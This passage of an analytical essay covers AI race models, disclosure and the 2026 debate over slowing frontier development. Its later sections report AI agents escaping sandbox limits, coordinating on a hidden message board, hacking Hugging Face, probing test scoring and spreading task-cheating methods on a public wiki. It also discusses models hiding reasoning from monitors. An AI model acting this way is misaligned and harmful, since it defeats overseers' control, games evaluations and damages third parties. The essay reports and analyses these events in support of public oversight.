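5. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

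The number e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in capability and one team can't gain much on another by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The n teams are in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and s(1 − e) if it loses, so winning is worth se more, and the expected gain is ε × se/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/n.

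Each team keeps reducing its safety as long as it gains more than it loses by doing so. It stops when se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so s = min(1, μ/(ne)).

If μ and enmity (e) are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80%. Adding teams doesn't change how much a team gains by cutting corners. But each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, and it has less reason to be careful. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams each choose complete safety, while five each choose 0.4.

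### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the next by Δ. The second team can overtake by reducing its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it stays behind. Overtaking isn't worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if its lead is large enough.

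The larger a team's lead, the more careful it can therefore be. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the leader's safety is only 0.1. The average lead among n teams is μ/(n + 1), so average safety can't be higher than μ/((n + 1)e). That is always less than the μ/(ne) that the teams would choose in complete ignorance.

There is also a case in between, in which each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

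| μ | Enmity | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row, but a company can't bring it about by not publishing. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case described AI research in 2013 fairly well, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A company that has tested its model for months knows much about its own capability, so its choice is between the last two columns. Publishing reduces the danger when enmity is 0.5, increases it for two hostile teams when μ is 2, and otherwise makes almost no difference. The model is therefore a weak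 argument for keeping capabilities secret.

Publishing methods would change the other numbers in the model. It could reduce μ by making the teams more alike, and increase n by helping new teams to join, both of which increase the danger. It could also reduce enmity, which makes everyone safer. The two hostile teams in the top row have a 50% chance of disaster if they know nothing. If sharing their methods halved the enmity between them, the chance would fall to zero, but if it also brought in three more teams, the chance would rise to 60%. Whether sharing is a good idea depends on the size of these effects, which we can't learn from the model.

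### What later models found

The results depend on strong assumptions, including that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, which has two countries instead of n teams, a country with a lead of d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. A half-point lead gives a country a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.

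Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making capabilities public has two effects. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut back on safety to win if they learn they are close. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are very decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge. The researchers expect leads to be more decisive when developers are improving an existing technology than when they are still searching among many ideas. New AI models are mostly improvements on older ones, which counts in favour of secrecy. But a company that loses one round can release a better model a few weeks later, so even a decisive lead doesn't gain the winner very much.

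*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the original model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. A company that expected to bear more of the damage than its rivals, through lawsuits for example, would have more reason to be careful. The model also assumes that the losers can do no harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's carelessness matters more relative to the winner's. A model in which losers can cause harm is closer to the AI industry, where companies in second and third place also release their models.

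People may also behave differently from the teams in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a simplified race. Those who fell behind were more inclined to develop unsafely, although players were more careful when the risk to themselves was high. If companies react the same way, a leader that announces a big advance could make its rivals more reckless, even though a large lead is the safest situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

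A leader that publishes all its discoveries also loses the chance to bargain with them. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a deal in which a country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such deals can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce them.

### Can a safety warning speed up a rival?

A warning about a dangerous ability also reveals that someone has built a model with that ability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds such an ability and can warn the public. The warning contains no technical details and lets defenders reduce the risk, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up its own research.

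Suppose that 60% of the laboratories that find a danger have also made a big advance, and that a rival will speed up if it thinks the chance of an advance is at least 40%. If every laboratory that found a danger gave a warning, the rival would always speed up. But a laboratory with an advance has more to lose from a faster rival, so it warns less often. Because the rival knows this, it treats a warning as weaker evidence of an advance.

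Suppose that giving a warning is worth 2.3 to a laboratory. A laboratory that has made an advance loses 3 if its rival speeds up, and one that hasn't loses 1. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. By Ding's formulas, 8% of the laboratories with an advance and 18% of the others then give a warning, and the rival speeds up half the time. If a subsidy doubles the value of giving a warning, twice as many laboratories give one, but the rival speeds up every time.

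There is some evidence that companies respond to news like this. Ding notes that OpenAI began an effort to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours that others had made a breakthrough. It is less clear whether OpenAI responded to Anthropic's warning in April 2026 that its Mythos Preview model had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded a programme, running since February, that gave security specialists access to its models, but public records don't show whether the warning changed its plans. Anthropic had also published test scores with the warning, so rivals didn't have to guess how good the model was.

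So openness about safety isn't quite as harmless as Bostrom suggested. But in Ding's model, a laboratory's warnings still reduce the overall risk of an accident if its only reason for giving them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. This is because it gives a warning only when the protection is worth more to it than the harm from a faster rival. Its warnings may not reduce the overall risk if it also has something else to gain, such as a subsidy or good publicity.

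### From GPT-2 to 2026

When Bostrom's article appeared in 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. Two years later, OpenAI held back the weights of the larger GPT-2 models, but two students outside the company knew enough about the model to rebuild it. By 2023, OpenAI was keeping most of GPT-4's technical details secret, including the hardware. A company worried only about misuse would have had little reason to hide the hardware.

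Google DeepMind became more secretive too. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists there, reported that the company had made it harder to publish research to protect its lead (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Some strategically important papers on generative AI had to wait six months. The rules also made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in the company's products, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its rules to protect its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

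Delaying publication by six months protects a method for about as long as it's likely to be valuable, then lets everyone use it. That seems a reasonable compromise for a training technique. A delay is much harder to defend for a paper about a weakness in a product, because people are using the product in the meantime and competitors' products may have the same weakness.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind would be unlikely to release something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists use it to look for new drugs. But the reported embargo covered generative AI papers that might help competitors, so it may not have affected research like AlphaFold.

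Secrecy may also have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. Bostrom had pointed out that the best young scientists want to publish because publishing builds their reputations. According to figures Nolan reports from the data company Zeki, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. The rules were probably a minor cause, though. The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan mentioned rival pay offers, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the race, and Anthropic, which says little about its training methods, hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025.

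In 2026 the leading companies almost immediately publish what their models can do but say very little about how they built them. A company that cared only about sales would choose something close to this, because test scores attract customers and publishing methods helps competitors. It also fits much of Bostrom's advice, since the same companies often publish safety results and keep their training methods secret. The Interconnects essay concludes that most drawbacks of transparency are competitive, if we accept that the top companies won't release the weights of their best models.

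### How much could companies disclose at little cost?

Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked a group of academics for advice on AI policy in 2024. In their response, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, list five things that people often say transparency would damage, and give an answer to each:

- **Privacy.** Disclosures could reveal personal information, but very little of what the public needs to know is personal.
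- **Security.** A description of a weakness could help attackers. Companies can describe risks in general terms and tell those who can fix a specific flaw before they tell everyone else.
- **Trade secrets.** Companies can publish what their competitors already know, and give more sensitive information to the government.
- **Freedom of expression.** Forcing a company to publish something may violate its right to free speech. American courts are more likely to accept a requirement if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable.
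- **Innovation.** Reporting takes time, but companies already produce much of the information for their own use.

They also argue that public disclosure makes action more likely, because journalists, researchers and campaigners, as well as officials, can use the information. This is their reply to critics who say that disclosure achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it.

Bommasani and colleagues also say that the industry is "not at the Pareto frontier", meaning that companies could disclose more while giving up little or nothing else of value. They strongly believe this but don't measure what companies would lose. The claim is convincing for some kinds of information. They want companies to say how long outside testers had with a model, how much access they got, who paid them and whether they were free to publish what they found. A company could write all this down in an afternoon, and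 competitors would learn almost nothing from it. For instance, when journalists asked in April 2025, Google could have named the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 without revealing anything about how it had built the model.

The claim is less convincing for other kinds:

- Only the company knows which of its secrets it thinks competitors already have, so it can withhold almost anything on those grounds.
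- Bommasani and colleagues expect greater openness to reduce lawsuits overall, but that's little comfort to a company whose own training data could get it sued.
- News of a dangerous ability can make rivals speed up even if it includes no technical details, as Ding's model shows.
- The answer on security relies on the experience of computer security, which Shevlane and Dafoe warn against applying to AI without checking that a repair exists.

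Most companies in the 2025 transparency index didn't publish their risk tests on release. Even if disclosing more does little harm to society, it can do a lot of harm to the company. A bad test result gives away no trade secrets and may save users from harm, but it can lose the company a customer. Companies will often keep such results to themselves unless customers insist on seeing them or the law requires it.

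## Why keep up the pace while warning about the risks?

In September 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote that AI development needed to slow down, but both companies kept developing stronger models. Supporters of speed argue that people would get the benefits of AI sooner, that stronger models could defend against dangerous ones, and that rivals might overtake a company or country that slows down.

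### The arguments for speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. If AI will bring such cures, a year's delay means some people die who would have lived. But this is a reason for speed only if the delay wouldn't prevent something worse.

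Suppose that AI would bring equal benefits in each of the next 100 years, but that there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys them all. Going ahead at once is worth 90 years of benefits on average. Waiting a year leaves 99 years, so it is better if it brings the chance of disaster below about 9.1%. Someone who counts only the next ten years gets a different answer. Going ahead is then worth nine years of benefits, and waiting a year can't beat that even if it removes the risk completely. A patient with a fatal illness may therefore reasonably want more speed than a healthy 20-year-old does. (If a disaster would leave people worse off than they are today, waiting is worth more than these numbers suggest.)

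Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, and he favours slowing down despite the hopes for medicine. Companies could keep selling their current models while they take longer to develop the next ones, so a slowdown would postpone only some of the benefits.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. For the argument to work, four things have to be true:

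1. Other AI systems will become dangerous, because people train them to do harm or because they pursue aims of their own.
2. Defenders will need very capable AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections.
3. Defenders will be able to use a stronger model before attackers have one as good.
4. The stronger model will be safe enough to trust with the job.

Pachocki makes a good case that the danger is coming and that defenders will need help. It is less certain that defenders will get the best models first, and Pachocki worries most about the safety of those models. OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, that summer, so people can also need protection from a leading developer's models.

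The fear of being overtaken applies to both companies and countries. In a statement quoted by the legal website Lawfare, Anthropic calls its existence "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies in front. This assumes that one company's restraint wouldn't stop the technology, that a less careful company would take its place, and that the leader has real influence over what the others do.

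A company in the lead also makes its rivals go faster. Amodei concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which says that leading helps Anthropic to pull others towards good safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Amodei thinks the influence on safety has been worth the acceleration. Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), since Amodei also says that a company can set an example from second place. Every developer that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can use Amodei's argument, although they can't all be right.

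US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the national version of this argument on 8 September. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". But if the United States is ahead, this is only a reason not to slow down by more than its lead. Amodei, who also wants democracies to stay in front, argues that their advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that they can hold China back in other ways, such as stricter controls on chip exports. Bessent's argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, since coming first is no protection otherwise.

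### What OpenAI published in September 2026

OpenAI published two posts on Sunday 6 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Astra. One was Pachocki's essay, and the other, *Research acceleration* (2026), described how much of OpenAI's research its AI was already doing.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

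These figures measure activity rather than results. If a researcher leaves three agents running for eight hours and all of them fail, that still counts as three agent-workdays. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the number as more than three days of "research output", a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, noted that readers could easily take it to mean three extra researchers. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these numbers, because agents don't speed up every step and computing power remains limited.

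Some of the other evidence is more directly about results. Agents' success rates rose between January and July on tasks at several levels of difficulty. Fewer researchers were coming to sessions where other staff helped them fix broken experiments, and one team had stopped holding these sessions. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and researchers rarely delegated high-level planning to agents.

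OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself. That is a fair reason to be cautious about the word "intern", though most of the figures are specific enough for an auditor with access to check.

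The company said it published all this because people need to know how fast AI is developing inside the leading laboratories to have a say in it. It even wants a law requiring companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors with little human help. Outsiders can rarely observe research speed, so the publication was a real gain in transparency.

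### Do Pachocki's two recommendations fit together?

Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement if AI continues on its present course, and thinks nobody is prepared for it. Developers can't yet be confident that a model will keep to human values in situations unlike its training, so they need to watch what it does. OpenAI does this mainly by reading the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while it works.

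This method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which the company has to supervise, and a model under supervision may learn to hide things. Models are also getting better at controlling their written reasoning, and they can do more without writing any. Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has made enough progress on these problems to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards.

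Kahn calls the defence argument circular, because the proposed defence against the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI, and finds it "somewhat contradictory" for Pachocki to want a slowdown as well. Building stronger models for defence is compatible with slowing down, up to a point. A company can limit the pace of training to what it can check, and use its existing models for security in the meantime. Pachocki says there is a narrow window to use "the best available models" to protect important systems, which doesn't require a new model.

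Equipping defenders and checking safety conflict when attackers' models improve faster than a developer can check its own. If the developer waits, defenders may lack the tools they need. If it goes ahead, they may get a tool that nobody can trust. Pachocki insists that confidence in safety should limit scaling, which implies waiting, but doesn't explain how defenders would manage. A slowdown that included the other leading developers would ease the conflict, since attackers' models would improve more slowly too, but a slowdown by only one company would make it worse.

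That may be why Pachocki distinguishes between what OpenAI does and what everyone should do. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. But Pachocki says he isn't claiming that greatly speeding up this research is the right choice for researchers collectively.

### Amodei's promise and Coxon's resignation

Two days after OpenAI's posts, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to the company's race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligent system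 aligned with human intentions.

Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger but differ over Anthropic's bet that careful people inside a leading company can make its models safer or influence its rivals. Hubinger has good reason to stay if that bet is correct, but Coxon was right to leave if their work mainly helps the company to race.

In the first pacing essay, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote in bold type that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of agents might do. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could perhaps take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

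The plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify them.

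Anthropic's only immediate commitment was to let in the evaluators. They could help enforce a slowdown, because they would notice if a company secretly broke a promise, but letting them in doesn't slow anything down. The slowdown itself depended mostly on what other companies and governments did. Amodei also said that pacing didn't mean halting training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

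Amodei argues for slowing down in 2026 but not in 2023, when campaigners first called for a pause, because researchers couldn't have used the time well then. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act independently, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. This is a strong point about laboratory research, but Amodei also says that a slowdown would give society time to decide how to use AI, and society could have used that time in 2023 as well.

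Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let in independent evaluators too.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay appeared.

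Under American antitrust law, agreements between competitors to offer customers less are suspect. If all the bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves, customers have nowhere else to go, and the bakers can charge more. An agreement between companies to improve AI more slowly can look much the same, even if they make it for safety. A court would have to decide whether a few approving public statements amount to an agreement at all.

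The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they object to companies taking a "shortcut" by replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They also accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could kill everyone, but thinks private deals between powerful companies make that outcome more likely.

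The companies say they can't slow down alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research. The plaintiffs cite this statement as evidence that the coordination began before September. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues includes a similar pressure, since a team that takes more care than its lead allows loses to a rival.

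The lawsuit was no surprise. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny could discourage companies from working together on safety even when this is clearly beneficial. Three months before the suit, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggested that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver before starting work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

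The companies would also need to catch cheats and agree on what they were limiting. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed using a language model's "loss" as the measure. Loss is a score for how badly the model predicts text in the first stage of training, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company could promise not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a particular milestone. Companies would adopt these limits individually, which might make them easier to defend in court than a joint agreement.

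On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, which AI companies rarely reveal. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

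A limit on computing power would have gaps too. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit set at 10²⁶ would not have applied to those models, although some were the most advanced of their time.

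### What the slowdowns changed in practice

OpenAI slowed part of its work and published figures on what happened. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down a service it used for training, which it later restored with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. For about two and a half weeks, it used most of its computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models to test the new safety and security measures. It also began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

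On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing that Astra-class models used in the work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. But researchers gave other models 17.2% more computing, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

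The restrictions slowed work on the model that worried OpenAI, while most of the computing power moved to other models. That could still reduce the danger if the others are less capable, but it slows the company's research much less than people might expect from the word "pause". OpenAI drew a similar lesson and suggested that discussions about pace should cover how companies use the computing power a restriction frees. It released Astra about a month after the two-week pause ended. Later in September, it announced a second pause in training after agents had again escaped a secure environment, according to a Fortune headline.

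It's harder to tell what Anthropic's promise changed. By November, outside evaluators had begun work there, and the White House had backed similar arrangements across the industry. Amodei also said the company had taken first steps towards following its own proposals for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures on how much of the company's research was done by AI, how well people oversaw its agents and how it divided its computing power. The company expected these figures to change "if there were coordination", so it still seemed to be waiting for others to join in.

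METR examined Anthropic in October with unusually deep access and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Because the comparison covers a whole year, it can't rule out a slight slowdown after the September essay. Kaplan's charts don't suggest a large one, though. They include unreleased internal models from August, September and November, and the November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

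Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list important evidence that it couldn't discuss. Anthropic's reason is serious for anyone who wants the industry to slow down, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about a question on which METR itself was very uncertain.

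### Lobbying and credibility

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused technology companies of "messaging one thing" and then paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. Bores cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. In the essay published that same week, Pachocki had suggested that outside auditors could enforce mandatory safety standards.

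According to Axios, OpenAI answered that it was working on safeguards that governments didn't yet require, including a formal policy for telling the public about serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted that it had no such policy yet and called this "the big issue". This was candid, but it didn't explain why the company had opposed the audits.

A better defence might be that OpenAI wants one national law. In June, the company published a blueprint for putting recent and pending state laws into a federal framework (Khan, 2026). A company can sincerely prefer one set of rules to fifty. But while there is no federal law, a company that defeats a state's audit bill, whatever its reasons, leaves that state without compulsory audits.

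Anthropic's record is mixed too. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic first opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. By November 2026 Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also argued that complying with the law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Those positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are better evidence of sincerity than a general warning.

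The warnings can be candid. Pachocki told customers and regulators that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its own models, which is unlikely to help sales. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most successful AI companies. An employee who shares Coxon's fears and stays has less to lose by saying so, but still risks annoying colleagues and investors.

Warnings can also be good marketing, since a frighteningly powerful model sounds worth paying for. In an essay for business customers, OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure to show what buyers could achieve with its agents. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the safety rules Amodei favours would burden competitors, especially those that release open models. Quartz read an earlier warning by Amodei as partly "a positioning statement". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic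 was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that affects everyone equally suits the leading company because that company keeps its lead. Karpf agrees that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

If the companies believe their own warnings, Coxon's charge of recklessness becomes more serious. A company that thinks its product might kill everyone needs a very good reason to keep building it. Companies usually argue that others would build it anyway, and less carefully, so their work reduces the total risk. Outsiders can't easily test that claim, and the company making it has a large financial interest in believing it.

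The same warning can be honest, useful for sales and a poor excuse for continuing, so people can learn little about a company from the warning's tone. They can learn more from what the company gives up. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, who has followed the company closely, thinks it sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that goes against its own interests. OpenAI gave something up with its two-week pause, though by its own figures its total computing fell little under the later restrictions. OpenAI could answer Bores more directly by supporting a state audit bill that applied to it.

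## What happened in 2026 when results came out fast and incidents came out late?

Good news usually reached the public sooner than bad news. Anthropic published one mathematical proof within about two weeks of its model finding the central idea, while most of the incidents OpenAI disclosed by mid-October were three to five months old. But OpenAI announced its worst incident, the break-in at Hugging Face, only a day after tracing it to its own AI agents.

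### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from each other, but they got round both restrictions.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking that its own data was safe. On 19 July an alarm prompted OpenAI's staff to look into what the agents had been doing, and on 20 July they compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI had taken nine days from the start of the break-in to discover its own part in it, and it told the public the next day, 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

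Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In the same report, the company describes some earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board inside the company's systems, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to the hacking test. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
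- On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down, tightened some restrictions and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

The break-in began four days after the restart. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

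It is hard to say when OpenAI "knew" about the message board, because one team had seen it in late May but the leaders responsible for handling incidents still hadn't grasped its importance in early July. The company first described the board publicly at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), ten weeks after the team had noticed it.

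The 21 July announcement had a soothing headline about two companies that "partner to address" a security incident, but its text was more candid. OpenAI named the released model that had taken part, admitted running the test with some safeguards off, and said it was tightening its systems "at the cost of research velocity". It thought the agents had been after the test answers, apparently wrongly, since METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. But OpenAI had called its findings preliminary, and readers were better off with an early account that needed correcting than with no account for five weeks.

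Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that within three days of the first announcement, some AI executives were demanding more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. The report appeared 36 days after the announcement.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also let in outside investigators. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at its offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their 91-page account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

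The investigation shows why a full explanation takes time. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that a word they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was an agent's name. OpenAI also gave them too narrow a set of transcripts at first, and supplied a fuller one after they pointed out the gaps.

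METR was only partly independent of OpenAI. It took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from the last week of that period. OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. METR says that, apart from cuts it marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

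METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and cuts. They stand by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this influence, but readers should allow for it when they judge the report's tone.

The investigation's greatest limitation was its scope, which left out the warnings from May and how OpenAI had run its own inquiry. As a result, the public learned much about what the agents did in one week of July but very little about what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. METR has since argued that investigators need to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also suggests starting with narrower investigations,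 which could establish the basic facts sooner.

### The German wiki

In May, other OpenAI agents began leaving messages on DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone could edit. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents made more than 15,000, many of them to share ways of cheating on tasks that OpenAI had set. When the site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

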